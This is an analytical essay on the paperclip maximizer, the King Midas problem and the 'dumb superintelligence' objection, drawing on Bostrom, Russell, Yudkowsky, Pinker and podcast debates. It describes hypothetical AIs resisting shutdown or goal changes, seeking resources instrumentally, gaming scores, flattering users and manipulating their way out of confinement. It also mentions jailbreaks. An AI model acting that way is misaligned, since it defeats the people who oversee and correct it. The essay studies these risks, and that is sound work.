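# Paperclip maximizers, King Midas and the "dumb superintelligence" objection in debates about AI risk

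## What the paperclip and King Midas examples say

A paperclip maximizer is an imagined AI that pursues making paperclips, or some equally trivial goal, at the expense of everything else. People who think advanced AI could destroy humanity use it to explain how a machine might do so without hating humans. They often pair it with the legend of King Midas, who wished that whatever he touched would turn to gold and got exactly what he wished for. Both examples come up often on podcasts and in public debates, as does the "dumb superintelligence" objection, which holds that a system clever enough to take over the world could not be foolish enough to pursue a goal its makers plainly did not intend. The strength of this objection depends on what happens in the original stories, and retellings have changed both.

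### The paperclip maximizer

Writers usually trace the paperclip example to *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a short paper by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003). Bostrom defined a superintelligence as a mind far more capable than the cleverest humans at almost everything, and he counted social skills and general wisdom as well as scientific creativity. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify, because it is good only at chess. Social skills matter for what follows because they include working out what other people mean.

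The paper mentions paperclips twice, first in discussing motives and some pages later in discussing risk. In the first passage, Bostrom writes that it seems perfectly possible for a superintelligence to have a "completely arbitrary" sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible, and to resist any attempt to change it. He doesn't explain how the machine came by this goal. He claims only that such a mind could exist, an early statement of what he later called the orthogonality thesis (that, in principle, nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal). In the second passage, a well-meaning team of programmers makes "a big mistake" in designing the goal system, and the resulting machine turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In this 2003 version, Bostrom doesn't say what the mistake was or that anyone ordered paperclips.

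*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) describes a final goal as an end that an agent values for its own sake. An instrumental goal is one the agent pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. The imagined machine's final goal is to make paperclips, and its instrumental goals include getting steel and electricity and staying switched on. Resisting changes to its final goal is also instrumental. Bostrom argues that an agent whose top goal is X judges each option by how much X will result. If the agent came to want Y instead, less X would probably result, so it has a reason to keep its current goal. Bostrom offered this partly as reassurance, because a machine that began with a friendly top goal would keep it for the same reason. He also doubted that the argument applies to humans, who may have no identifiable top goal.

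A machine of this sort is an optimizer, a system that searches for the action that scores highest on some measure. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described how it works in a conversation that appears in MIRI's *Sam Harris and Eliezer Yudkowsky on "AI: Racing Toward the Brink"* (2018). The system repeatedly works out which course of action leads to the most paperclips, then takes it. On his account, it doesn't need anything else, including an opinion about people.

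Bostrom returned to the example in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where the machine converts the Earth and then ever larger pieces of the observable universe into paperclips, according to the passage in Rhizome's *Bostrom's Basilisk*. In a commentary for the IEET (the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies), the philosopher John Danaher explains where the example fits among the disasters Bostrom describes. One category is "perverse instantiation", in which the machine achieves its goal in a way its programmers never considered. A machine told to make people smile paralyses their faces into a permanent smile. If the programmers rule out interference with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The paperclip machine belongs under "infrastructure profusion", in which the machine builds something enormous to serve a modest-looking goal. Danaher regards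 this as a special form of perverse instantiation. The machine understands what a paperclip is and makes good ones, but it makes too many and uses up too much in the process.

Giving the machine a limited goal may not make it stop. Suppose the goal is to make at least a million paperclips, and the machine ranks its options only by the probability *p* that it has succeeded. Once it has counted a million, *p* is very close to 1. But Bostrom argues that a sensible reasoner never puts *p* at exactly 1, because counts and sensors can be wrong. Making more paperclips, or building a bigger computer to check the count, would raise *p* slightly, so the machine would do that rather than stop. Letting it stop at 95 per cent might not help either, because it might reach 95 per cent in a way no human would choose.

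This argument works only if the agent cares about nothing but the million paperclips. In *Superintelligence 12* (2014), her notes for a reading group on the book, Katja Grace points out that an agent with a short time horizon, or with goals that take few resources to fulfil, would have less use for long-term investment. Danaher said he did not know what to make of Bostrom's replies, which seemed to him to add possibilities without settling how likely any of them was. The limited-goal argument is best taken as a warning that "enough" is harder to define than it looks, and is weaker as a prediction about any particular machine.

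Bostrom used paperclips as a stand-in for any explicit goal, according to the account of an interview with him in Salon's *Our weird robot apocalypse* (2014).

### King Midas

The fullest ancient version of the Midas story is in the eleventh book of the *Metamorphoses*, by the Roman poet Ovid. Peasants in Phrygia capture Silenus, the foster-father of the god Bacchus, and bring him to King Midas, who feasts him for ten days and returns him to Bacchus. In gratitude, Bacchus lets Midas choose his reward, and Midas asks that whatever he touches turn to gold.

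In Ovid's *Metamorphoses* (trans. Brookes More, 1922), Midas is delighted with the gift at first and tries it on a twig, a stone, an apple and the doorposts of his palace. When his servants bring him a meal, the bread hardens in his hand, the meat turns to gold between his teeth, and the wine becomes liquid gold in his mouth. Hungry and thirsty, he begs forgiveness, and Bacchus has him wash the gift away at the source of a river near Sardis.

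Bacchus knows that the wish is foolish when he grants it. In Ovid's Latin, he is sorry that Midas has not asked for something better (*indoluit, quod non meliora petisset*). More's English goes a little further and has him grieve that Midas chose "for harm". In the Latin, the poet says the gift will do harm, which suggests that Bacchus thinks poorly of the wish but leaves open how much he foresees of what will happen when Midas tries to eat. Either way, he does not misunderstand the wish. Judging by how readily he takes the gift back, he could also have acted differently.

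Bacchus does not misunderstand Midas either. Midas is overjoyed with the power, imagines a world made of gold, and comes to hate the power only when he tries to eat. Before then, he would have said yes if Bacchus had asked whether he really wanted *everything* he touched to turn to gold. His mistake was in what he wanted, or in forgetting what else he wanted, and a better listener could not have found those other wants in his words.

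Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, took the name "King Midas problem" from this legend. The problem is that one gets exactly the objective one stated and finds that it left out things one cared about. In the AI Podcast's *Stuart Russell* clip, he compares the gods to a machine that engineers build to optimize whatever objective they put in. In his telling, the king's family also turn to gold, and Midas dies of misery and starvation. In Ovid's version, the family isn't in the scene and Midas doesn't die. The added ending makes the story a better warning about AI because it removes the one feature of the poem that fits badly, which is that Midas can apologize and Bacchus is able and willing to annul the gift. Bostrom's paperclip machine resists any change to its goal, so an engineer who came to regret the goal would be too late to change it.

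### Three ways for it to go wrong

Speakers use these stories to illustrate at least three different failures, and seldom say which they have in mind.

One possible failure is a misread instruction, where the system takes words literally because it does not grasp what the speaker meant, like a household robot that hears "draw the curtains" and fetches a pencil. Neither Bostrom's paper nor Ovid's poem describes a powerful agent with this problem, but some popular versions of the paperclip story suggest one. *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, an article on the site of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), describes the danger as a powerful agent that "lacks common sense", then tells of a machine that collects paperclips, buys them, steals them and perhaps turns the whole Earth into a factory. Bostrom even suggested in 2003 that people could enlist a superintelligence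 to work out the real intention behind a badly worded request, though he added that this was no excuse for carelessness about its top-level goal.

Midas illustrates a misspecified objective. The goal given to the system omits or distorts something people value, and the system pursues that goal competently. Russell credits the mathematician Norbert Wiener with an early form of the worry, that we must be certain the purpose we put into the machine is the one we really desire. Russell thinks that correctly writing down the full range of human concerns in advance is possible in theory but extremely unlikely in practice. The frozen smiles are another example, as is the paperclip machine if its designers gave it the goal "as many paperclips as possible". Danaher reports that some researchers call this the "literalness problem", an unfortunate label because it suggests that the system misinterprets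 the goal, when the goal itself is wrong.

The cleanest illustration of a misspecified objective has no listener at all. Yudkowsky, in *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, imagines a pocket device, the Outcome Pump, that contains a tiny time machine. The user specifies how likely the device is to reset time after each possible outcome, and only histories without a reset ever happen. In effect the pump multiplies the ordinary probability of each outcome by the chance that no reset follows it:

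new probability of an outcome ∝ old probability × (1 − reset probability)

If the device resets with a probability of 99 per cent when a fair coin lands heads and 1 per cent when it lands tails, the odds shift from even to 99 to 1 in favour of tails. The device has no mind and does not accept instructions in English.

The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building, and the user, who is in a wheelchair, cannot go in. The user holds up a photograph of her so that the pump's scanner can identify her, and sets the reset probability to fall as she gets farther from the centre of the building. The user then shouts "Get my mother out of the building!", for luck, and presses Enter. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. A firefighter would also have got her out, but the setting rewarded only distance, and the explosion may have moved her farther.

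The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and outcomes in which the user presses it have a reset probability of nearly 1. As the user reaches for it, a burning beam falls from the sky and crushes the user. This looks like the paperclip machine's resistance to being altered, but nothing in the device wants to resist. The resets have made histories in which someone presses the button very rare. Changing the setting to forbid the explosion doesn't help much either, because the mother then falls from a second-storey window and breaks her neck.

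The user wanted her to go on living, unburned and not terrified, and would also have cared somewhat about the family dog. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes the whole of human morality. This very strong conclusion depends on a device that can steer events down almost any physically possible path, and he excludes genies that are not very powerful or intelligent. It is hard to dispute the narrower lesson that a short description of a goal leaves out most of what people care about, and that a strong enough search will find the gaps.

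The pump understands nothing, so the story cannot show that an AI would fail to understand. Yudkowsky made this point himself in a May 2024 note, after readers had cited the essay as evidence that he once expected superintelligences to have trouble grasping human values. He replied that the essay is about how much one would have to get a machine to *want*. For the same reason, the story cannot show what a machine would do if it did understand. The pump's user had no way to enter "what I mean" as the setting, but the makers of an AI that understands people may be able to do so.

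The remaining failure is an unintended goal, which a system acquires in training although nobody stated or chose it. The programmers Bostrom described in 2003 design a goal system, whereas the developers of a large language model train it first to predict text and then to follow instructions and carry out tasks. The second stage usually includes reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour that earns a higher score more likely. Nobody writes a final goal into the model at any point. If users' ratings supply the score, a system that aims to help people and one that aims at high ratings may behave alike throughout training, and the developers cannot tell from the scores alone which they have. In the "language agents" that Tarsney describes, a person gives the trained model an objective in ordinary language, the model draws up a plan, and the surrounding software carries it out and revises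 it in light of the results. Whether that objective becomes the system's own final goal is a further question.

Yudkowsky says his own version of the paperclip example was about an unintended goal. The Alignment Forum's *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly "Paperclip maximizer")* records his explanation that the makers gave the machine some other goal, but its internal processes settled on something that looks arbitrary to humans, such as tiny molecular shapes like paperclips.

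The objection that a superintelligence "would know what we meant" directly answers the worry that it would misread an instruction. A system that cannot understand an ordinary request lacks one of the abilities that make up superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, so people who fear only that kind of mistake can stop worrying about superintelligences, though not about weaker machines. The objection is not enough by itself when the objective is misspecified. Bacchus knew that Midas's wish was a bad one, but he granted it and Midas went hungry. When a system has an unintended goal, there may be no instruction behind that goal to interpret. Knowing what people meant could still help in both cases, for instance if developers managed to build a system whose goal was to do what they meant, but that needs a separate argument.

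## How the examples are used on podcasts and in live debates

On podcasts, the paperclip maximizer and King Midas usually come up when a host asks why a machine would hurt anyone, or why people couldn't just switch it off, and the guest answers with a story. A story that addresses one worry well can mislead a listener who has a different one.

### Midas and the fixed objective

Stuart Russell told the Midas story on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* some years before ChatGPT appeared, and again on *The Diary of a CEO* in December 2025. In the earlier episode, *Long-Term Future of Artificial Intelligence*, Fridman asked whether he worried more about superintelligent AI or about very powerful AI whose values differ from ours. Russell said he was mainly working on the problem of machines that pursue objectives people don't share. He used the Midas story to warn about the field's habit of building an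 optimizer and then giving it a fixed objective. He also mentioned the folk tales in which a genie grants three wishes and the third is always to undo the first two.

Fridman asked whether anyone could put human values on paper, and Russell soon turned to an alternative. He said a machine should never take its objective as "gospel truth", because it will then treat whatever it does in pursuit of that objective as correct, even while people jump up and down shouting that it is about to destroy the world. A machine that is uncertain what people want can learn from the shouting that they dislike an action it had treated as reasonable, which gives it a reason to stop.

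Russell was criticizing one way of building machines, in which a person decides in advance what the machine should minimize or maximize. He saw the same approach in statistics, control theory and operations research. He did not claim that every intelligent machine would behave like the gods in the Midas legend. The machine he proposed is close to what sceptics have in mind when they say that a superintelligence would know what we meant, but engineers would have to build it that way, and he thought they had not been doing so.

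Fridman loved the idea, which he described as teaching machines humility. He then applied it to the Soviet Union, where he was born, and to the harm people did in the twentieth century when they were certain of their objective. Russell went along with this and compared corporations to machines that maximize quarterly profit. He also gave the example of social media companies, which set an algorithm to maximize clicks. The algorithm can get more clicks from people whose tastes are predictable, so, he argued, it ends up pushing users towards extremes that make them easier to predict. He gave no measurements to support this claim, and it needs some. Still, the example fits the Midas story well, because the companies chose an objective that sounded reasonable and the software pursued it without any misunderstanding.

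### The coffee robot

Connor Leahy, who runs an AI safety company called Conjecture, used a different example in Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). The host, Spencer Greenberg, had raised the common objection that if an AI starts doing dangerous things, we'll turn it off. Leahy began with his "old school answer". If you tell a robot to fetch you coffee as fast as possible, it may burst through your wall and run over your cats on the way to the kitchen. When you reach for the off button, the robot stops you. It has no will to live, but it compares the futures in which you do and don't press the button, and picks the one in which it can bring you coffee.

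Leahy went too far in concluding that any system trying to achieve a goal has an incentive to stop people from shutting it down. Russell's machine also has a goal, which is to do what people want, but it is uncertain what that is. It can therefore treat someone reaching for the off button as evidence of what they want. Leahy's robot resists because its only goal is to get coffee.

The story is easy to misunderstand because it contains two separate problems. The robot does damage on its way to the kitchen because "as fast as possible" is a misspecified objective that leaves out any concern for walls and cats. The struggle over the button could happen even if the order were sensible, because staying switched on is an instrumental goal for a robot that cares only about coffee.

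Soon afterwards, Greenberg asked whether a really intelligent AI wouldn't know what we meant. The psychologist Steven Pinker has put the same objection to Russell, and the investor Marc Andreessen has put it to Sam Harris. Greenberg explained it with a retelling in which the robot was just told to go and get a coffee and went on a "murdering spree". He left out Leahy's "as fast as possible", which was the reason for the damage. Without that phrase, the robot seems not to understand that people don't want anyone murdered for a coffee, and the natural reply is that a smarter robot would know better. Greenberg was passing on an objection he often hears, not trying to ridicule the example, but a single retelling changed it into a version that the objection defeats.

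Leahy didn't go back to correct the wording. He said the problem was whether these systems care about what we want. He then turned to ChatGPT, which could explain its makers' intentions quite well but would stop following them when a user typed the right "jailbreak" (a prompt that gets round a model's training).

His newer answer to the off-switch objection, which didn't involve a robot, was that people won't switch the systems off because companies' valuations depend on deploying them widely and hobbyists run open-source versions at home. Greenberg added that off switches at 90 per cent of companies wouldn't solve the problem if the other 10 per cent had none. This answer is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on a theory about machines' goals. But it explains less, because it gives a reason to think that people would fail to stop a dangerous machine without showing why the machine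 would be dangerous.

The coffee robot came up again two years later in the Making Sense episode *Can We Survive AI?* (2025), where Harris interviewed Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, about their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Harris described people who see no reason why an AI, which did not evolve by natural selection, would develop drives that nobody programmed into it, such as a desire to survive. Soares replied with the example of a robot that has to cross a busy road to fetch coffee. It avoids walking in front of a bus because it couldn't fetch the coffee if it were wrecked.

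Soares's version has no cats, no hurry and no off button. Listeners are less likely to mistake it for a story about a badly worded order, because nothing in it sounds like one. But it also establishes less than Leahy's version, since most owners would be pleased to have a robot that avoids buses. A listener would still need the button scene, or another argument in its place, to conclude that the robot would fight its owner.

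### Strawberries, staples and paperclips

Early in 2023, Yudkowsky appeared on Bankless, a podcast about cryptocurrency. One of the hosts, Ryan Sean Adams, asked why an AI would hate us and want to kill us. Yudkowsky answered with the paperclip argument, but didn't mention paperclips. He said that the AI would neither hate people nor love them, and that people are made of atoms it could use for something else.

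Adams then asked why it was so difficult to give an AI even our basic notions of morality. Yudkowsky answered with the example of copying a strawberry. The copy must be identical to the original down to its cells, and the AI must not destroy the world while making it. He thought nobody knew how to build an AI that would do this. The request is easy to state, but carrying it out takes technology that doesn't exist. The AI must be able to invent that technology, so nobody can make the problem safer by using a stupid machine.

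The strawberry example illustrates a different failure from Yudkowsky's earlier story of the burning building, in which a short wish left out most of what the user cared about. In a later question-and-answer session with the same hosts, he said the problem was that developers could not reliably get even a simple goal into a machine, not that people would fail to convey the subtleties of human values. He said that whatever goal the machine ended up with would be one that nobody chose.

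The hosts had trouble keeping this point in mind. Adams summed it up as a lack of tools fine enough to program morality into a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky returned to the strawberry example. Within a few minutes, Adams asked whether an AI's goals would be just the ones people had programmed into it, "like make an identical strawberry". He was now using the strawberry as an example of a goal people had given a machine, although it had been introduced as a task nobody knew how to give one. Yudkowsky answered that the whole point was that we do not know how to get goals into a system.

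Paperclips came up when Yudkowsky talked to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a few weeks later. Patel had said that anyone who makes strong claims about the death of humanity needs a theory with a record of good forecasts. Yudkowsky replied that his prediction came largely from ignorance. He didn't know whether the future would be paperclips, staples, tiny spirals, or little objects that output very predictable text. Then he caught himself getting into specifics when he had meant to make the opposite point. He argued that someone who has no idea how the matter in the solar system will end up should spread their probability over all the possible arrangements, most of which have no humans in them, though he conceded that things were not quite that bad.

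Patel did not accept that all arrangements were equally likely. Yudkowsky revised the claim to cover all the things a machine might be maximizing. Patel answered that we know something about those, because we know what developers train the systems to do and what data they use, though he conceded that this guarantees nothing about the drives that result. His objection still addresses the most important step in the argument, which is deciding which outcomes to count as possible. "Paperclips" is a reasonable name for an outcome that people would find worthless, but the probability of such an outcome depends on that decision, and Yudkowsky's office-supply examples don't show how to make it.

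In a later interview with the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, the host, Patel, raised the example himself. He opened by saying that GPT-4 "doesn't seem like a paperclipper thing", since it understands human values and can explain why nobody should turn the galaxy into paperclips. He was treating the paperclip machine as a kind of personality and checking whether GPT-4 had it. Carlsmith was worried about systems that make sophisticated plans, understand their own situation and act on the plans they rate highest. He did not claim that GPT-4 had a paperclipper's personality, and he doubted that it often chose its words by planning. He considered what a model says weak evidence about how such a system would rate its plans, because developers can train a model to say what they want to hear.

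Carlsmith then used paperclips in an unusual way, to put the human listener in the machine's position. He had asked Patel to imagine waking up to find that Nazi children were training him to be a good Nazi. Patel objected that he would despise his trainers' values, and that he had no reason to expect an AI to despise ours. So Carlsmith changed the trainers into people who love paperclips. He asked whether Patel, who might not despise paperclips, would be comfortable if these people altered his neurons directly until he wanted to make them. Paperclips here represent human values as they might look to something that doesn't share them, and the example makes Bostrom's point about resisting a change of goal much easier to feel. Patel answered with a child who grows up in a religion and wants to keep going to church, because the child already values strengthening the faith. He suggested that an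 AI that hears "be helpful" from the start might welcome more training in the same way, and Carlsmith agreed that it could.

### When listeners hear a forecast

Bostrom's paperclip machine began as an illustration of what sort of mind is possible. Podcast listeners probably won't go back to check how much he claimed for it, as a reader easily can, and they remember the machine rather than the point it illustrated.

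The Bankless interview shook Adams. He dropped the questions he had planned about cryptocurrency, asked how long humanity had left, and recorded a warning for the start of the episode. Yudkowsky said he had no way of knowing, and that it could be three years or fifteen. Adams was right to take this as a forecast, and Yudkowsky had even described how an AI might kill everyone at the same moment with microscopic machines. But the strawberry example illustrated a difficulty in building AI and, like the staples, was not a step in that forecast. To get from the difficulty to everyone's death, Yudkowsky needed further premises, including that somebody will build a superintelligence before anyone overcomes that difficulty.

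The follow-up questions were mostly about those premises. One listener asked how an AI without a body could use anybody's atoms. Adams asked why an AI couldn't leave Earth and ignore humans. Yudkowsky replied that an AI would spare humanity if it cared about people a tiny bit, but that getting it to care a tiny bit is the same problem as getting it to care completely. A listener could accept everything he said about strawberries and still doubt this answer.

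Leahy told Clearer Thinking that he disliked giving concrete scenarios because they lead to what he called "futurist whack-a-mole". When he describes one way things might go wrong, someone finds a detail that doesn't work and dismisses the whole class of arguments. He has a point, but a vivid scenario can also convince people who have never examined the argument behind it.

Greenberg avoided the problem by choosing a more believable goal. He said people use paperclips "for historical reasons", and that he had always found it easier to think about an AI told to make as much money as possible, since plenty of companies might really ask for that. This delighted Leahy, who had recently tried AutoGPT, a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop so that it could plan and act. Its sample goal was to make as much money as possible. He asked Greenberg to imagine a thousand copies of an AI as clever as the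 mathematician John von Neumann, all told to maximize money, that never slept and had no fear or mercy. They might start by trading shares and go on to hacking the stock market, blackmail and hiring hitmen.

Greenberg agreed that blackmail was possible, but said there was still a big gap between that and the end of the world. Replacing paperclips with money makes the machine's goal more plausible but the catastrophe less plausible. A machine whose goal is paperclips doesn't need customers, whereas money is worth something only while somebody will accept it (unless the machine's goal is just a large number in an account). Greenberg himself suggested that the gap might be closed if the system worked out that it could make more money by first becoming much more powerful. This is the same instrumental reasoning as in the paperclip story, and it needs the same defence.

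Some of the older thought experiments also look strange now because their inventors were trying to be generous to their opponents. On Making Sense, Harris recalled the time Yudkowsky had spent on the idea of an AI sealed in a box, whose makers would have to decide whether to let it out. In reality, Harris said, companies seemed to release anything useful to millions of people almost at once. Yudkowsky explained that his opponents used to say they would put the AI in a fortress on the moon. He couldn't prove that future companies would be careless, so he argued that the AI would be dangerous even if they were careful, because it could still manipulate the people it talked to. That was a sensible way to argue at the time, but a newcomer who hears one of these examples about very cautious engineers today may take it for a description of how the industry works.

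### "Grown" rather than built

In 2018, Yudkowsky explained the danger to Harris using the example of a paperclip machine. When Harris asked in 2025 what the basic problem was, the first answer he got was that developers grow modern AI systems rather than craft them. Leahy had said much the same to Greenberg in 2023, but by 2025 it had become the opening argument, with coffee robots as a secondary example.

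When Harris asked for a layman's explanation, his guests said that developers begin with an enormous collection of numbers that at first produces random guesses about the next word in a text. The developers feed in text, which might start "Once upon a time". An automatic procedure called gradient descent calculates whether each number pushed the guess towards "once" or towards some other word, and adjusts it slightly. The procedure repeats this over most of the text the developers can find. The developers understand the procedure but don't know what the resulting numbers mean, and there may be hundreds of billions of them. One guest recalled a Microsoft chatbot that had professed love for a reporter and tried to break up his marriage, and said its engineers could not look through the code for a line about blackmailing reporters and change it from true to false.

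The other new explanation compares training with evolution. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares said that our ancestors' liking for sweet and fatty things led them to eat healthily in the environment where they evolved, but people later invented Oreos and Doritos. Yudkowsky had used ice cream and condoms as similar examples on Bankless. Natural selection favoured whatever spread people's genes, but it produced people who enjoy sex, use contraception and have little interest in donating sperm. He and Soares argue that an AI may likewise acquire drives that go together with good behaviour during training but lead to different behaviour once it has more options.

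Both explanations describe unintended goals, and they avoid the trouble Leahy had with the coffee example. Neither involves a foolish order, so a listener can't object that a clever machine would have understood the order better. They also describe how companies make the systems that people use, which the paperclip story was never meant to do.

The older failure easily comes back into the discussion. In Greenberg's second interview, he mentioned programs that play video games to get the highest score and end up going round in circles to exploit a glitch. Soares split this into two problems. The first, the Midas problem, is choosing a target that you would still be happy with if a machine pursued it extremely hard. The second is getting the machine to pursue the target you chose rather than something else, which he thought was the more pressing problem for today's AI.

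He admitted that the line between the two is blurry, and gave the example of chatbots that flatter disturbed users. If none of the people whose ratings train a model are losing touch with reality, their ratings fit "help people" and "flatter people" about equally well. One could then say either that the developers specified the wrong objective or that they had the right one in mind and the model learned a different one.

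The comparison with evolution also has weaknesses. Greenberg pointed out that companies do much more than leave a model to grow. They fine-tune it on examples of good answers, have people rate its outputs, train a second model to predict those ratings, and add written instructions. He said GPT-5 was plainly under better control than GPT-3 and asked whether that wasn't a reason for hope. Soares answered with the example of birth control, and Greenberg asked again in nearly the same words.

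Soares's fuller reply was that one would expect good behaviour in training whether AIs are coming to care about the right things or about something odd that happens to coincide with them. In terms of probability:

odds after seeing good behaviour = odds before × P(good behaviour | right goals) ÷ P(good behaviour | odd goals)

If the two probabilities are equal, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. This is correct but incomplete, and it is a useful warning against judging a system by how it does on the tasks it trained for. But Soares also said that the cases where AIs go off the rails are evidence for odd goals. If so, a fall in the number of such cases must be some evidence against them. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the remaining tests put the system in situations that are really new to it.

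Patel had challenged the comparison with evolution itself in 2023. He told Yudkowsky that most people still want children and have them, so humans have not drifted very far from what evolution selected for. Yudkowsky asked him to suppose that parents could have healthier and smarter children by replacing all their DNA with something better. He expected many to accept, which would show that they want children but don't care about genes. Patel said this was a guess about an offer nobody had made, and that the evidence so far was grounds for hope. Yudkowsky compared this to concluding in 2023 that the calendar would never show 2024 because it never had before. Patel replied that we have much better reasons for expecting a new year than for predicting what people will prefer. He also thought AI developers had an advantage over evolution because they work deliberately and in small steps, but Yudkowsky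 denied that anyone was being careful yet.

The newer explanations also take longer to tell. A listener can repeat the paperclip story in a sentence, while Harris's guests had to explain how a computer learns to predict the word "once". And since nobody knows what an AI's unintended goals would be, the speaker can't describe what it would do with its power. When Greenberg asked for the basic argument, Soares gave a short version and then said it might be too abstract. To do better, he would need to know which question Greenberg wanted to pursue: whether AIs can get smarter, how they would do it, why they would want strange things, why wanting strange things would lead them to kill us, or how they would manage it.

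## The "dumb superintelligence" objection and its versions

The "dumb superintelligence" objection is a short argument with two premises:

1. A superintelligence would understand what people mean.
2. A system that understands what people mean will act on it.

A superintelligence asked for some paperclips would therefore not fill the world with them. Anyone who says it would commits what the AI researcher Richard Loosemore named the fallacy of dumb superintelligence.

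People who use the paperclip and Midas examples usually grant the first premise and dispute the second. Bostrom counts social skills as part of superintelligence, so he could hardly deny the first. In the Midas story, Bacchus understands Midas and grants the wish anyway. One exception is the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who told The Hub, a Canadian news site, in 2023 that a mismatch between what we intend and what we write down could lead to actions that "maybe the AI doesn't realize" are bad for us. His worry is about comprehension, so the first premise is a fair reply to it.

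Sceptics don't all rely on these two premises. Their objection comes in at least four versions, which need different answers. The definition version is that a system that pursues one goal regardless of everything else doesn't count as intelligent, so no superintelligence could be a paperclip maximizer. The comprehension version uses both premises to conclude that the system would see what we wanted and do it. The design version is that engineers would never give an untested system one vague goal and control of everything. This version doesn't depend on what the machine understands. The many-goals version is that real artefacts balance many goals at once, so a machine with only one is unlike anything people build.

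### Intelligence by definition

Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, has used all four versions, often within a minute or two. In the Lex Friedman Podcast episode *AI in the Age of Reason*, he said that a self-driving car on its way to the airport would not take the shortest route if that meant driving through people, trees and fences. He said that an intelligent system by definition takes several constraints into account, and that one that pursued a single goal and ignored every side effect would be "artificial stupidity".

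The car is a poor example for this purpose. It stays on the road because its programmers included roads and pedestrians in its task, as Pinker partly acknowledged when he said that mowing people down isn't what we mean by the shortest route "when we program it". If they had left out the pedestrians, the car would be just as good at finding short routes but far more dangerous. Whether it counted as stupid would then depend on how we define the word.

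The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell used the definition version against Russell on the Munk Debates podcast. According to *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a write-up of their debate, she imagined a general-purpose AI that uses up all the energy in the universe to carry out a simple task. She thought it a mistake to call such a machine superhumanly intelligent, because it would lack common sense that even humans have.

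According to the write-up, Russell and Mitchell were using the word "intelligence" in two different senses. Russell meant the capacity to steer the future flexibly towards a wide variety of goals. Mitchell meant something closer to being friendly and helpful, as when we call a dog intelligent because of how it responds to us, although it doesn't steer the future very much. Her sense may even be nearer to everyday English, but adopting it doesn't make anyone safer. Engineers might still build a machine that isn't intelligent in her sense but is extremely good at acquiring energy, and people who fear AI would still fear that machine, whatever it was called.

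### Common sense as part of the package

*We shouldn't be scared by 'Superintelligent AI'* (Mitchell, 2019) makes a better argument, based on how minds work. It discusses Russell's example of a superintelligent climate control system that has to bring carbon dioxide back to pre-industrial levels and decides to reduce the human population to zero. Mitchell doubted that anyone could build such a machine, which would have to surpass people in general wisdom and social skills, keep all the speed and precision of a computer, and still lack common sense. In humans, intelligence is bound up with emotions, desires and a sense of self. If a generally intelligent machine ever exists, she argued, its objectives will develop with the rest of its mind as it lives among people rather than simply being inserted, and its common sense and values will temper how it pursues them.

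She took an illustration from the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who suggested in 1979 that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast. Our neurons perform elaborate calculations, but we can't load a grocery bill into them and read off the total. A thinking machine might be equally cut off from the fast arithmetic in its own circuits. This is a good reason not to assume that a thinking machine would have every strength of a computer. But it is less reassuring than it looks, because a person can add fast with a calculator, and a thinking machine could use one too.

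Mitchell said that she could not prove her view. Her paper *Why AI is harder than we think* cites evidence from neuroscience and psychology that human thought is deeply integrated with the rest of the nervous system. That evidence comes from evolved creatures, and it leaves open whether another kind of system could be very capable without the same integration. Towards Data Science's *Existential risk from AI* also reports her belief that AIs will be "socialized", because people will build them to be of value to people, and that they will pick up common sense and ethics in the process. But she accepted there that capable systems might find dangerously creative ways of reaching their goals that their programmers neither anticipated nor wanted, which is very close to the King Midas problem.

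In a June 2023 interview with The Hub, before a Munk Debate in Toronto, Mitchell instead emphasized that existing AI systems are simply tools, with no desires or agency. This can be a good reason to doubt that a current system will pursue paperclips, but it isn't a reason to think that the system would do what we meant. It also differs from her earlier argument because it treats a tool as safe for lacking values, while the socialized machine she had described was safe because it had values of its own.

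Pinker stated the comprehension version most sharply in his essay *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, where he called the Midas and paperclip scenarios "self-refuting" because they depend on two premises. The first is that humans are gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI, yet idiotic enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. The second is that the AI could work out how to transmute elements and rewire brains, yet would wreak havoc through elementary misunderstandings.

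Only the second of these is about what the machine understands, and it applies only to stories about a misread instruction. It doesn't address one of Pinker's own examples, in which an AI learned about happiness from pictures of smiling faces and might therefore cover the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. The fault there is in the goal the AI learned rather than in its reading of an order, and a better understanding of English would not by itself correct it.

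Harris (2023) and the investor Marc Andreessen discussed the alignment problem (how to get an AI to pursue what people want) and the large language models of the day in *Debating the Future of AI*. Those models had made the first premise much easier to believe. Three years earlier, Pinker had complained that if you asked a digital assistant for nearby fast food that wasn't McDonald's, it would give you a list of McDonald's.

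### Pinker and Russell in 2020

Pinker made that complaint to Russell on a Future of Life Institute podcast, *Steven Pinker and Stuart Russell on the Foundations, Benefits, and Possible Existential Threat of AI* (2020). For the first hour they agreed about most things, including that deep learning alone would not produce general intelligence. Russell's favourite example of its limits, which he admitted might be apocryphal, was Siri responding to "Call me an ambulance" by saying it would call the speaker Ann Ambulance from now on. Pinker also accepted that intelligence doesn't give a system any particular goal.

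The host, Lucas Perry, asked whether superintelligent AI was a threat to humanity's existence. Pinker said that when he first heard the paperclip example he thought it was a spoof, and added that human bodies are a poor source of iron. He objected that even stupid artefacts have more than one goal. A car has to get from A to B, but it also has brakes, a steering wheel, a muffler and a catalytic converter. He said the designers in these stories would have to be idiots to give a system control of the planet's infrastructure without testing it, and the system would have to be an idiot to pursue one goal regardless of its other effects.

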